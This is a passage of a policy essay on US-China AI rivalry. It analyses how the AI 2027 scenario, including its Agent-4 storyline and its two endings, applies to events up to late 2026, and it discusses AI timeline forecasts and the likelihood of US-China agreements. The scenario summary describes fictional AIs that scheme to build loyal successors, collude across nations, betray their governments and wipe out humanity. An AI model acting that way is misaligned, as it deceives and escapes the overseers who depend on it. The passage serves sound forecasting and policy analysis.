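A more informative exercise would have American officials play Washington and Chinese officials play Beijing, with a real delay on messages between them. The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua would be a good place to try this. Organisers could give half the groups a working incident channel and keep everything else the same. If those groups attacked much less often, that would be direct evidence that the channel helps, at least among people who already meet to discuss these dangers.

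### How rivalry drives both endings of *AI 2027*

The best-known written scenario about a race between the US and China is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In their introduction to an interview about the group's work, Rodriguez and Cox wrote that millions of people had read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China is short of chips, so Beijing brings its AI researchers together and concentrates its compute in one protected zone. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces towards Taiwan.

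By autumn OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its makers find signs that it is misaligned, but China is only a couple of months behind. A committee of officials and company executives must decide whether to keep using it.

In one ending, they continue because they fear losing the lead. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and each government gives its AI more weapons and factories because the other is doing the same. The two countries' AI systems eventually negotiate a peace treaty and design a new system to enforce it. That system secretly serves the AIs that made it, and it later wipes out humanity.

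In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and has OpenBrain build a model whose reasoning people can follow. The United States can accept the delay because the government gives OpenBrain the chips of its American competitors. In 2028 the two countries agree to replace their AI chips with ones that can run only systems that obey their treaty. But China's AI is misaligned and betrays Beijing during the negotiations in return for a share of the resources in space. Humanity survives, but a small group of Americans has enormous power.

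In both endings, rivalry limits how much time the committee thinks it has. The theft narrows the American lead, which strengthens the case for continuing, and the slowdown is possible only because merging the American companies' compute protects that lead. Both treaties come after people have lost the ability to check what their AI systems are agreeing to. If that part of the story is realistic, an agreement would be worth much more if governments reached it before they started relying on AI to negotiate.

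### *AI 2027* and events up to December 2026

| Main assumption in *AI 2027* | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research in 2027 | Already happening, and about five months early on one estimate |
| One American company is far ahead of the others | Several are close together |
| Beijing centralises AI research and compute in 2026 | Transformer saw no concerted move to centralise compute as of May |
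| China steals the best American model in February 2027 | Not yet due, though Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying models through distillation |
| The two countries reach no agreement on AI until 2028 or later | They have an official dialogue and have agreed to set up an incident channel |
| Any slowdown begins after a scandal, in autumn 2027 | Anthropic has already delayed training its next model |

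The *AI 2027* scenario has so far been more accurate about technology than about politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 and a dispute similar to that year's over Anthropic's model Fable. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but coding agents have clearly succeeded.

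The difference in the number of leading companies matters most when the leader tries to slow down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) retells the story with two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. A company with a one-month lead would have very little time to replace a misaligned model, even if China had no AI industry.

Still, a company has now slowed down without a government committee telling it to. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run over concerns about safety and self-improvement. It also reports that OpenAI called for a slower pace but made no concrete commitments. In *AI 2027*, the danger from China is the main argument against such a delay, so a Chinese model catching up would test whether Anthropic's delay lasts.

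### Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research

The AI Futures Project also publishes probability forecasts, which changed a lot during 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, were only slightly earlier.

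The November forecasts were much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

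Most of the simpler methods used to check the conclusion gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well but are not independent, because several rely on the same recent data from Anthropic. METR would also not have been surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, there would be much less reason to move the forecast.

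Short timelines leave little time for diplomacy. Asia Society expected the official AI dialogue to take at least one to two years to become productive. By then, according to the November forecast, AI may already be doing most AI research. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also warn that if American companies build AI capable of this soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps its weights.

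The forecasts could also worsen relations. In Two Moonshots, players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. An American official who reads that AI research may be automated within a year could conclude that talks with China are urgent, or that they are too slow to be worth pursuing.

### Forecasts of agreement and conflict

There is less evidence about how likely a US–China agreement is. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as its recommendation, not a prediction.

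Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the individual authors give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. Their analysis also suggests about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He is right that the scenario is not evidence that such a deal is feasible, but it can still help governments work out what they would have to build if the politics changed, as the politics of verifying nuclear tests did after 1988.

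A 48% chance of failure over ten years is about 6% a year, if the risk is the same every year. An agreement that had to last only two years would have about a 12% chance of failing, so a short joint pause looks far more achievable than a decade of restraint. But assuming a constant risk is optimistic for the first years, when inspectors would be new to the work and neither country would have a record of keeping its promises.

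80,000 Hours' estimate comes to about a 13% chance of a great-power war in a decade. Together with the 48% figure, this suggests that an AI agreement would be much more likely to break down than the two countries would be to go to war. Governments should therefore plan for an agreement to fail in peacetime, for example by deciding in advance how they would keep exchanging warnings.

None of these numbers measures how much good relations reduce the risk. To measure that, forecasters would have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe twice, first assuming that the AI dialogue continues until 2030 and then assuming that it collapses in 2027. The difference between the two estimates would be a rough version of Ord's measure of a risk factor. It would probably overstate the effect of the dialogue, because the talks are more likely to survive if AI develops slowly and tensions over Taiwan stay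 low, and those conditions would reduce the risk even without the talks. Forecasters could reduce this problem by assuming the same pace of AI progress and the same situation around Taiwan in both estimates.
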